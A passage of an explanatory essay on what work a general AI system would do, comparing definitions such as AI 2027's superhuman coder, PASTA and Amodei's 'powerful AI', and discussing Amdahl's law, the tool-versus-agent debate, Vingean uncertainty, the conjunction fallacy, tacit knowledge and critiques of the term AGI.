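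*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a much smaller job but sets a much stricter standard. Its "superhuman coder" writes the programs for experiments that people still choose. It can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but far faster and more cheaply. A supplement to the scenario specifies that the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

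A company could check most of this by measuring the system's speed and computing cost, so the superhuman coder is a far more precise forecast than a system that does "most economically valuable work", though it is much less informative about the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose coding because they expected its automation to speed up AI research, which would then produce systems that could do other jobs.

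### All of research

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the term PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") for AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or a collection in which some systems might write papers, others criticize designs for experiments or factories, and "manager" systems assign the work.

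Karnofsky wanted to avoid arguments about AGI. PASTA could be narrower than AGI, and might be very bad at counseling couples or mending roofs. He cared about research because new ideas have always depended on the number of people available to have them, and the population grows slowly. Machines that could generate ideas, including ideas for building more such machines, would remove that limit.

The most detailed description comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He first published it in 2024. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, repeats it word for word. His "powerful AI" has six properties:

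- **Intelligence.** It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- **Access.** It has everything that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments, and give people instructions or take them.
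- **Independence.** It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks, and it asks for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
- **No body.** It exists on a computer, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment that are connected to one.
- **Numbers and speed.** The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or other software may slow it down.
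- **Teamwork.** The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular kinds of work.

Amodei summarizes advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He is less exact about their speed, putting it at 10 to 100 times human speed in the definition and "hundreds of times" later, before settling on ten actions for each human action.

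### Seven job descriptions

The table rewrites the seven descriptions in the form an employer might use. Some entries are the most natural reading of a loose phrase.

| Description | Inputs | Tools | Output | Independence | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Whatever the job brings, from legal files to dirty plates | Those of the job | The normal results of paid work | That of a human employee | Acceptable to an employer |
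| Coffee test | An unfamiliar home and the householder's answers | A robot body and the householder's equipment | A cup of coffee, served in another room | May ask questions but gets no physical help | The householder's taste |
| OpenAI's charter | Not stated | Not stated | Most economically valuable work | "Highly autonomous" | Better than humans |
| Drop-in remote worker | Messages, documents and meetings | The company's usual software | Finished projects | Weeks at a time | A capable new employee |
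| Superhuman coder | Experiments that researchers have chosen | Code and a share of the company's computers | Working research software | Does the coding but doesn't set the research agenda | 30 times as fast as the best engineer |
| PASTA | Existing science and new experimental results | Not stated, but must include ways to run experiments | New science and technology | Needs people for little or nothing | Speeds up science dramatically |
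| Powerful AI | Text, audio and video | A computer and any equipment connected to it | Proofs, books, software, directed experiments | Weeks at a time, with questions | Above the most capable people |

A superhuman coder might never speak to a customer. Powerful AI would fail the coffee test and roughly half the jobs in Nilsson's sample until someone connected it to a good robot. PASTA might not be able to run a hotel. None of the seven descriptions specifies who is responsible for mistakes, so they describe jobs but not roles, as section 1 uses those terms.

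### A million copies at ten times the speed

A company that needs a second accountant has to find and train one. A company with one AI accountant can start a second by running the same program on another computer. If a million copies each work at ten times human speed, then in one hour they do

1,000,000 × 10 = 10,000,000 hours of work,

which is as much as ten million people do in that hour. People also go home. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so copies that never stopped would match 10 million × 168 ÷ 40, or 42 million full-time workers.

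Running more copies of a system helps with work that can be split up, while running it faster also helps with work that must be done in order. If a company has 10,000 contracts to check and each takes a lawyer one day, 10,000 copies working at human speed would finish in a day. Extra copies wouldn't help with a single design project in which every step depends on the one before. If that project would take a person ten weeks, a system working ten times as fast would finish it in one.

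Ten million people don't achieve ten million times as much as one person. If ten million chemists look for the same drug, many of them will test the same molecules. Researchers also tend to try the most promising ideas first, so later hours usually yield less. Copies of one model may share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them checking a proof could all miss the same error. They will also spend some of their time waiting on experiments, because working faster doesn't make cells divide faster.

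*AI 2027* guesses at the size of this effect. In the scenario, a company runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times, or as many hours of work as 1.5 million top engineers. The company's progress on better algorithms becomes only about four times as fast, because other parts of the research hold it back. The fourfold figure is an assumption, not a measurement, but it shows that even in a forecast of very rapid change, results can grow much less than labor.

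Copying also weakens a standard reason for thinking that people would still have work. A Foresight Institute post cites comparative advantage, the principle that both sides can gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. If she could start another copy of herself for a dollar an hour, she would no longer have that reason to hire a secretary. The post also quotes the economist Robin Hanson on the possibility that machines will do almost all jobs for less than a person needs to live on.

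### When 1% of the work stays slow

Karnofsky's critics asked what would happen if AI could do nearly everything in research but not all of it, and in *Weak point in “most important century”* he called this the weakest point in his argument. AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or be able to run them but fail to get a regulator's permission. People might also not trust it with some tasks. The small amount of work left over would then limit how fast research could move.

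The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 99 days' worth of it instant while the last day's worth stays at human pace. The project now takes one day, so it is 100 times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI can make it any faster. If AI handles only 90 of the 100 days, ten remain, and the most anyone can gain is a factor of ten. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point about computers in 1967:

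speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the fraction of the original working time spent on tasks that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster those tasks become.

| Share that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When 90% of the work is automated, speeding up that 90% from 100 times human speed to infinite speed hardly changes anything. Automating some of the remaining 10% would help much more.

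Even these ceilings can be optimistic. A hospital laboratory might have one pathologist who has to sign every report and is already busy all day. If AI does all the other work instantly, each report may come back sooner, but the laboratory can't issue more reports until someone else is qualified to sign.

Economists have applied the same reasoning to whole countries. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites a calculation by the economist Chad Jones that output would rise by only 50% if AI did all cognitive labor, about a third of the economy, infinitely well. The formula gives the same answer, since 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) is 1.5. In a related model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, automation puts output only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% after 40.

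The simplest reply is that the ceilings are very high. A hundredfold speed-up would fit a century of research into a year. Even a tenfold speed-up would be extraordinary, and it is roughly what Amodei has forecast for biology, where he expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. His forecast is consistent with as much as a tenth of the work staying at human pace.

Karnofsky accepts the arithmetic but argues that only a few activities would have to be fully automated. He suggests that it might be enough for AI to develop ever better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. Each would help make more of the others, so energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively even if hospitals and courts carried on as before. He admits that he hasn't shown how AI could do each of these activities without waiting for people, and that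 his confidence rests partly on conversations with people who seemed well informed. His list therefore illustrates the idea but doesn't give much evidence for it.

The time spent on experiments may also shrink. A laboratory held up by experiments has every reason to run more of them in parallel, replace some with simulations, and use its plentiful thinking time to pick the most informative ones. Karnofsky mentions virtual experiments as one way to speed up neuroscience. These methods shorten some delays more than others, since nobody can find out in six months whether a drug is still safe after five years.

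Much of the disagreement arises because people expect AI to do different jobs. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add at most 0.9% to GDP in ten years. Agrawal and colleagues point out that he leaves out changes to the process of science because he thinks large ones are unlikely in that time. Jones has considered growth of 10% a year in a thought experiment in which AI produces new ideas itself. Agrawal and colleagues treat AI as a tool that helps scientists search through possibilities, and they assume that human judgment will remain necessary for about a decade. That assumption guarantees a bottleneck, whereas PASTA by definition has almost none. A growth calculation can't show which view of AI's abilities is correct.

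### Adviser, agent or a set of services

Very different kinds of systems could do the same work. In 2012 Karnofsky criticized MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for assuming that a general system would act on its own. He gave the example of map software, which displays the best route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. A general "tool" could similarly calculate which action best served some goal, explain the result in a form that people could follow, and stop. An agent would also carry out the action. Cockpits have long had both kinds of systems, with a display that shows the pilot where to point the nose and an autopilot that can steer the plane itself.

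Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied that driving directions are an unusually easy case. The designers know that drivers want a short trip, and a driver can look at the route and understand what will happen. If someone asked a far more capable system how to cure a disease, it might produce a plan that no person could fully check, and a person's approval would be a weak safeguard if they didn't understand the plan. To explain it properly, the system would have to know which of the plan's many consequences people would care about, and building that knowledge into a machine is much of the problem that MIRI was already worried about.

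The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools even if the tools were safer. A trading program that had to wait for a person to approve each trade would lose money to one that didn't. He also thought that agents would be more capable, because a system that can act can choose what to look up, which experiment to try and when to stop thinking, instead of relying on what its user supplies.

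Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether there would be a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described general AI as a large collection of services, such as translating a document or designing a part, each with a limited task and limited resources. This resembles the box of narrow programs in section 4, except that some of the services would develop new ones. If a customer asked for something that no existing service could do, the collection could create a service to do it. The collection as a whole could be general even if no part of it had broad goals of its own.

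Work is hard to divide among separate services when its parts must be combined in one decision, such as a pilot's choice of where to land with a sick passenger. Drexler answered that planning can also be a service, with people choosing among the plans. That again raises Yudkowsky's worry about whether people can judge the plans, and Gwern's about how long people take to choose.

Companies have since built all three. A chatbot that answers a question and leaves the user to act on it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention that Claude has planned a route for a rover on Mars, a task very close to what his map software does. But the same language model becomes an agent when somebody gives it a browser, a password and an instruction to book a ticket. Whether a system is a tool or an agent has turned out to depend less on the model than on the software and permissions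 around it, so a developer who releases a general model as a tool can't count on it staying one.

Gwern's prediction about competition seems to be holding up so far, at least in programming. Amodei, who sells AI coding systems, writes that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI. His competitors also offer coding agents.

Drexler was partly right, since some systems, such as AlphaFold, have only one task. But he expected much of the range of tasks to be covered by many specialized systems, and today one language model can translate a letter, write a program and check a contract. Developers often sell access to these models in the way he imagined, where a user sends a request and gets back a limited result. They also build agents that split a large job among several copies of a model or use specialized programs for parts of it, and Amodei's definition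 of powerful AI allows for "several interacting models".

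## Why is that work hard to describe in advance?

The job descriptions in section 5 have gaps. OpenAI's charter, for example, names no inputs or tools. Even a careful author would have to leave some gaps, partly because of the technology and partly because people make predictable mistakes about probability, their own jobs and which tasks suit machines. Some critics still conclude from such gaps that the whole idea is empty.

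### Technologies without a fixed use

Engineers knew what an autopilot was for before they built one. Nobody could have said the same of electricity, which economists call a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries adopt, improve and build other inventions on. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg collected cases in which capable people misjudged inventions like this, often when the invention already worked:

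| Invention | What people expected | What it became |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | A pump for flooded mines | Power for factories, railroads and ships |
| Telephone | A business tool for short, specific messages, like the telegraph | A household device, and later a way to send faxes and data |
| Radio | Private messages to ships and other places that wires couldn't reach | Broadcasting |
| Computer | Fast calculation for a few scientists | Billing, ticket reservations, aircraft design and much else |
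| Transistor | Better hearing aids | The basic component of computers |
| Laser | Nothing of use to a telephone company | The light source for fiber-optic telephone cables |

New inventions usually start out crude, so people judge them by what the first version can do. In the late 1940s Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea that there would be a large market for computers. At the time, a computer meant something like ENIAC, which filled a large room and contained 18,000 vacuum tubes. If each tube had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, all of them would survive the day only about one time in six. Watson was arguably right about that machine, but he didn't foresee how small, cheap and reliable its successors would be. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences made the same mistake about jet engines. It concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft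 would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, and within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

It can also be hard to see that two jobs are alike. Solving differential equations and doing a department store's billing both consist of following instructions for handling numbers, so a machine that can follow any such instructions can do either. Yet as late as 1956, the computer pioneer Howard Aiken said that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to suit a department store's billing, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered".

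Some uses of an invention depend on a second invention. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to telephones. To see its use in telephones, they would have needed to foresee glass fibers that could carry light a long way. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, while the first fiber-optic one, in 1988, could carry 40,000.

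Other uses have to wait for people to reorganize. Factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but the gains didn't show up clearly in productivity figures until the 1920s. Owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a steam engine or a water wheel, and many waited for the old buildings to wear out. The share of American factories using electric power rose from a quarter in 1910 to three quarters in 1930.

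Even people who correctly predicted that computers would enter the home struggled to explain why. According to Hackaday's *Gift Idea from 1969* (2022), the usual suggestions were keeping recipes and balancing a checkbook. In 1969 the department store Neiman-Marcus put a Honeywell "Kitchen Computer" in its Christmas catalog. The Computer History Museum's *Bytes for Bites* reports that the $10,600 price included a cookbook, an apron and a two-week programming course. The computer had a built-in cutting board, but the cook had to communicate with it through binary switches and lights. Nobody bought one. The store's catalogs also offered airplanes and his-and-hers submarines, so the listing was probably not a serious market forecast.

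The Kitchen Computer was an ordinary Honeywell 316 inside. A closely related model, the 516, ran the first node of the ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet. Many cooks now look up recipes on a computer, usually over the internet, but that is a tiny part of what they use computers for.

Rosenberg calls his own evidence "anecdotal". He chose inventions that became important, and he didn't count the forecasts that came true. One of his examples is a correct forecast by David Sarnoff, who later led the company RCA, that radio would bring news and music into every home. The first uses of a general AI system should also be easier to guess than the laser's were, because the laser didn't replace anything, whereas a general system could take over work that people already do.

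But describing a new technology in terms of an old one can miss its later uses. In the 1830s people thought of railroads as feeders for the canals, and Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent is titled "Improvements in Telegraphy". Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" may likewise be accurate about the first uses of advanced AI but too narrow for the later ones.

Rosenberg did make one forecast himself, in the mid-1990s, when computers were widespread but had done little for measured productivity. Factories had taken 40 years to benefit from electricity, so he suggested that the computer's greatest economic benefits might still be to come. He didn't need to name any new uses for computers to make this forecast, and American productivity growth did pick up in the following years.

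### Knowing who will win but not how

Forecasters can't work out what a system more capable than they are will do by imagining themselves in its place, a difficulty that steam engines didn't pose. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this when he tried to write about a being with greater than human intelligence. The editor's rejection letter, quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The article uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unable to predict a more capable agent's actions while still predicting that it will reach its goal.

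For example, a beginner who could predict every move Deep Blue was about to make could play those moves and be as good as Deep Blue. No beginner can do this, though they can all predict that Deep Blue will win.

A beginner can expect Deep Blue to win without being able to predict its moves, even though the moves determine the result. Arbital explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the beginner, who has no idea which is best, gives each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random, with those same probabilities. The beginner now has the same forecast of the next move for both opponents, but should expect very different games. For Deep Blue, the 5% reflects only the beginner's ignorance, while RandomBlue actually chooses at random and will soon give away its queen.

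The meaning of an unexpected move therefore depends on which opponent makes it. Suppose a stronger player thinks a move has only a 1% chance of being played. The move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue does, it is probably better than the player realized, and the player should now expect to do worse.

The same reasoning applies outside chess. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict where the car will end up. That prediction requires knowing that the friend wants to go to the airport, can drive and knows the way. The visitor could predict neither the turns nor the destination of a stranger's car at the same intersection.

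*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends this from the chess program Stockfish to AI in general, arguing that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals. The obvious objection is that chess, unlike the world, has known rules and a fixed goal.

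Heninger and Johnson make part of this objection in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, arguing that some things are unpredictable no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. In a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. After about ten days, for example, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the usual weather at that place. Parts of human behavior may be unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate.

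One reader replied in the comments that reaching a goal often doesn't require much prediction. People can't forecast next month's weather, but they have ways to handle whatever comes. An expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. An autopilot corrects quickly for gusts without predicting them. This is a good answer when a system can keep observing and correcting. It is weaker when the system has only one attempt, or when equally capable opponents are working against it, as in a game between two equally strong chess programs, where nobody can confidently name the winner.

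The lack of a fixed goal is harder to get around. The rules of chess define winning, but a system told to "improve patient care" might aim for shorter stays, fewer deaths or better survey results. Arbital argues that an observer can infer something even without knowing the goal. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that it was built to move electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for. By the same logic, an observer might expect a capable system to acquire things that help with most goals, such as energy, though this is much less informative than predicting that a chess program will win.

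The work is also hard to describe in advance because we don't know all the rules that determine what is possible. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* imagines people in the 10th century using what they knew to set an upper limit on 20th-century technology. Some limits are safer to predict. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, points out that no AI will break the laws of physics or prove that 2 + 2 = 5. He adds that thought can't replace observation when the facts depend on history. Even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, a scientist would have to examine living things to discover that people are built from DNA. There is also no Vingean uncertainty in very simple domains such as tic-tac-toe, where a person can already play perfectly and nobody can play better.

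### The cost of detail

Many forecasters respond to complaints about vagueness by telling a story. They describe an AI accounting product, the firms that buy it and what happens to the staff, rather than just predicting that AI will change accounting. The story is less likely to come true than the general prediction, because every added detail also has to come true, but it seems more likely because it is easier to picture.

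The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people miss this. They described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second answer, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

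The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked another group to rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the longer one higher. When students had to bet on one of the statements, 56% chose the longer one. Training in statistics helped in some versions of the test but not in others. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake on the rating scale, but 85% of doctoral students in decision science made it when they ranked the two statements within a list of eight.

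Professional forecasters make similar errors. *Conjunction Fallacy* describes a test of 115 analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, although its event required an invasion in addition to the suspension. The analysts have a partial defense, because neither group saw both questions, and the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a danger that the first had overlooked. This defense doesn't apply to the students who compared the two statements about Linda, because they saw both side by side.

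The effect on a longer story is easy to calculate. Suppose a forecaster thinks each step below has a 70% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened:

1. By 2030 a company sells a system that can keep a small firm's books (70%).
2. Tax authorities accept the returns it prepares (70% × 70% = 49%).
3. Insurers agree to cover its mistakes (34%).
4. Most small firms buy it (24%).
5. The number of bookkeepers falls by half (17%).

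Every step is likely, but the whole story is almost five times as likely to be wrong as right. *Burdensome Details* therefore asks forecasters to justify each detail separately. For example, it asks a futurist whose prediction involves China to explain why it should be that country and not another.

Skeptics can misuse this arithmetic too. The 17% is the probability of only one route to the result. The number of bookkeepers could also halve because banks add bookkeeping to their accounts, or because governments simplify their tax forms. Similarly, a win for Deep Blue isn't extremely unlikely just because any exact sequence of chess moves is. The steps may also be linked. If tax authorities accept the system's returns, insurers may be almost certain to follow, so 70% would be too low. And anyone can make a forecast look hopeless by dividing it into twenty steps and giving each one 80%, which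 comes to about 1%.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes this difficulty in the debate over whether superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Skeptics complain that the warnings sound like bad science fiction, and understandably ask for detailed, plausible scenarios. But a more detailed scenario sounds even more like fiction and is less likely to happen exactly as described. If the warning lacks detail, critics dismiss it as hand-waving. Nielsen gives two more reasons why such scenarios are hard to supply. If a person can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. And a convincing description might help somebody carry it out.

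Nielsen still thinks it is reasonable to ask for more than intuition. When Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they explained which materials could be split and how this would lead to an explosion. Those details made the warning more credible because physics supported each one. Naming the first city to be bombed would only have made the warning more likely to be wrong. Similarly, the 200,000 coders in *AI 2027* are more useful as an illustration of how one development could lead to another than as a forecast.

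### What people can't say about their own jobs

A forecaster who lists the tasks people do now, instead of telling stories, will still miss part of the work, because people can't fully describe what they do. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called this kind of knowledge tacit. For example, people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. Cyclists stay upright by steering slightly in the direction they are falling, though most have never noticed this.

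Most jobs involve a lot of tacit knowledge. If someone asks a bookkeeper what she does, she may mention receipts, invoices and tax returns. She may not mention that she looks twice at a bill for a suspiciously round amount, or that she can tell from the owner's voice when to bring up an overdue loan, because these things don't feel like tasks to her. Employers find out how much their procedures leave out when workers protest by "working to rule", doing exactly what the written rules require and nothing more, and work often slows drastically.

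So a machine that can do every task on a list may still be unable to do the job. The same problem limited the medical expert systems described in section 3, because their developers could write down only what doctors could put into words.

But a skill that people can't explain isn't necessarily hard for a machine to learn. Few English speakers can state the rule that makes "a lovely little old house" sound right and "an old little lovely house" sound wrong, but language models get the order right because they learn from examples. So the fact that nobody can explain a task is a much weaker reason to doubt that a learning system could do it than it was to doubt that a programmer could automate it. Skills are harder to learn when the knowledge behind them leaves no record. A firm's emails and accounts contain much of what its bookkeeper knows, but not the owner's tone of voice.

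Forecasters rely on tacit knowledge too. Nielsen suspects that people disagree about the dangers of future technology partly because their training has given them different intuitions. These take thousands of hours to acquire, so an expert can't pass them on in a short argument. They can also fail when the technology is new. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, speaking "as an expert in explosives". But his expertise came from explosives that worked in a completely different way.

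### Hard for people, easy for machines

People also tend to assume that a task that is hard for them will be hard for a machine. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2024) says that the two kinds of difficulty are at best weakly correlated. Most people can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, but they can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at picking out the cats until the 2010s.

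This pattern is called Moravec's paradox, after the computer scientist Hans Moravec. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* recounts that in 1988 he observed that computers were already good at chess and IQ tests but lacked "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so the human brain does both without apparent effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it difficult because they aren't especially good at it.

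The examples people choose to illustrate advanced AI can be misleading, because a machine's abilities don't have to come in the same combination as a person's. Anyone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly clear a table, so among people the proof is a sign of much wider ability. People who saw Deep Blue win at chess could easily overestimate what else it could do, and anyone watching a robot fumble with a coffee pot today can just as easily underestimate the language model that controls it.

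Moravec's paradox is now often taken to mean that whatever is hard for humans is easy for computers, and vice versa. This can't be a general rule, because adding 2 and 3 is easy for both, and forecasting the weather a month ahead is hard for both. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* distinguishes this popular version from what Moravec probably meant, which was that reasoning takes little computing power while perception and movement take an enormous amount. Its title attributes the paradox to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging by the examples that come to mind most easily.

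The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. He argues that nobody has tested the paradox, that it can't predict which problems will be easy for AI, and that it mainly reflects what AI researchers find worth working on. This is plausible, since researchers have little reason to study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or that look hopeless for both, so the surprising contrasts get most of the attention. Erdil's weaker claim still holds, because if human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty, we can't expect to predict machine difficulty by assuming the reverse.

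### Planes that can't do a bird's job

A list of human tasks can mislead even when everything on it is accurate. Alexey Guzey's 2022 satire, *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, is narrated by someone unimpressed by airplanes. He points out that no plane has ever caught a live goat and thrown it off a cliff, as an eagle can. No plane can push a rival's eggs out of a nest, as even a cuckoo chick can, or stay as steady as a hummingbird in violent wind. He concludes that "general flight" is still far away, that pigeons' jobs carrying messages are safe, and that planes won't fundamentally change war, business or travel.

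The joke is older than today's language models. In Dresden Codak's *Artificial Flight and Other Myths* (2010), a bird objects to the cost of building a flying machine "when there are so many birds out of work".

The narrator's list measures how closely a plane resembles a bird. Planes became important because they could carry heavy loads a long way at high speed, which no bird can do. Engineers might be able to build a machine that hunts goats from the air, but few people would buy it. Nilsson's employment test has a similar weakness, because it measures machines against the jobs people have now. A system could be unable to do many of those jobs and still change a company by doing something no employee could, such as rereading every contract it has ever signed each time somebody asks a question.

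However, the satire's title is literally true. After more than a century of aviation, planes still can't do most of what birds do, and a farmer who relies on birds to eat insects can't replace them with planes. If a hospital wants to know whether a machine can replace a nurse, a list of the nurse's tasks is a sensible place to start, and every task the machine fails matters. The list is a poor guide only to how much the machine will change the hospital in other ways. The comparison also doesn't show that any particular AI system is like a successful airplane, since inventors built many aircraft that never flew.

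### What a forecaster can still say

Suppose a hospital manager asks a forecaster what a general system would do in her hospital in 2035. Based on the history of electricity and computers, the forecaster can predict that if the system is widely useful, some of its most important uses will probably be ones nobody has listed, and the largest gains may come only after the hospital reorganizes its work. But the forecaster can't use that history to identify the unlisted uses.

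Under Vingean uncertainty, a forecaster can still make a conditional prediction. If the system is better than the staff at scheduling operations and aims to reduce cancellations, cancellations should fall, even though nobody can say what the schedule will look like. The forecaster needs evidence for both conditions, which is much harder to get for a system that doesn't exist yet than for a chess program with thousands of recorded games.

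The conjunction rule is a reason to start with the broad claim. A forecaster could give a 70% probability that software will draft most of the hospital's discharge letters by 2035, without saying which company will make the software or why the hospital will buy it. A story about how this happens can still help the manager plan, as long as the forecaster gives that story its own, lower probability.

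Given a list of a nurse's tasks, a forecaster can say which ones an AI system is likely to do, but shouldn't conclude that it could do the whole job, because so much of what nurses know is tacit. Somebody would have to try the system on a ward to find out what the list left out.

The forecaster should estimate how well the system will do a task from its results on that task or a very similar one, not from how hard doctors find it. A high score on a medical exam is weak evidence that the system can calm a frightened patient. The manager should also get separate forecasts of how many of her nurses' tasks the system will take over and how much it will change the hospital, because it could take over few tasks and still change the hospital a great deal.

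## Does the vagueness show that the idea of general AI is empty?

A forecaster who can't say exactly what a general system will do may still be forecasting something real. But some critics argue that "AGI", or even "AI", refers to nothing definite, so a forecast that it will arrive in 2030 can't be right or wrong. A few also doubt that the machines can do what people say they can, which is a separate objection and needs different evidence.

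### One name for many machines

The linguist Emily Bender objects to the term "artificial intelligence" itself. People use it for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, choose chess moves, transcribe speech, recommend films and match photographs of the same face. Bender argues that grouping these programs together is part of a sales pitch, because it suggests that one technology does all these things and could learn to do almost anything. She writes that they are separate systems built for separate purposes, even if some share components.

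She is right about most of the systems on her list. AlphaFold can't transcribe a phone call, and its success with proteins is weak evidence that some other program could schedule a hospital's operations. A forecaster who presents Deep Blue, AlphaFold and ChatGPT as three steps toward a general system makes the mistake she describes. But her list also includes large language models, and one language model can translate a letter, correct a program and explain a chess opening without a separate part for each job. "AI" can be a poor name for the whole group even if one member does many kinds of work.

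Bender also warns that researchers use "generalization" for very different achievements. A spam filter generalizes when it sorts an email it has never seen. A learning algorithm generalizes when developers can use it for both spam and X-rays, training it separately for each. In the most ambitious sense, a machine generalizes when it learns as flexibly as a person does. Bender complains that researchers have treated large data sets and varied tests as evidence of this flexibility when they had shown something more modest.

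Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to the word "general" and calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". She told Scientific American that general intelligence doesn't exist in people or machines, because different problems need different abilities, and these can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. She expects machines to face similar limits.

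The trade-off may well be real, but it limits a company less than it limits a child, because a company can run one copy of a model that tries unusual ideas and another that checks plans. A system can also be broad, like a family doctor, without being the best at everything.

A term can be used to sell things and still have a clear meaning. James Watt popularized "horsepower" to sell steam engines to people who owned horses. He defined it as 33,000 foot-pounds of work per minute, so buyers could check whether an engine delivered the promised power. Companies have promoted AGI for years without agreeing on any standard that a buyer could check.

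### Definitions that give opposite answers

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) finds that none of several popular one-sentence definitions works. "Human-level intelligence" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or which tools. "Able to solve any problem" is an impossible standard, because mathematicians have proved that no program can solve certain problems. Limiting the definition to a list of solvable problems avoids this, but then the definition depends entirely on what is on the list. Majumdar concludes that a claim to have AGI is undefined, rather than false, until somebody specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and how much time and computing power the system may use.

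The frequency of the tasks matters because Majumdar measures generality as an average:

generality = the score on each task × how often that task comes up, added up over all the tasks

Suppose an assistant scores 95% on routine letters and 20% on unusual ones. Its average is 87.5% in an office where 90% of the letters are routine (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20), but 57.5% in an office where only half are.

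Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. If the first office sets a pass mark of 87%, the assistant passes. If unusual letters then rise from 10% to 11% of the total, its average falls to 86.75% and it fails. But the assistant is almost as useful as before, and the result changes only because the pass mark is so close to its score.

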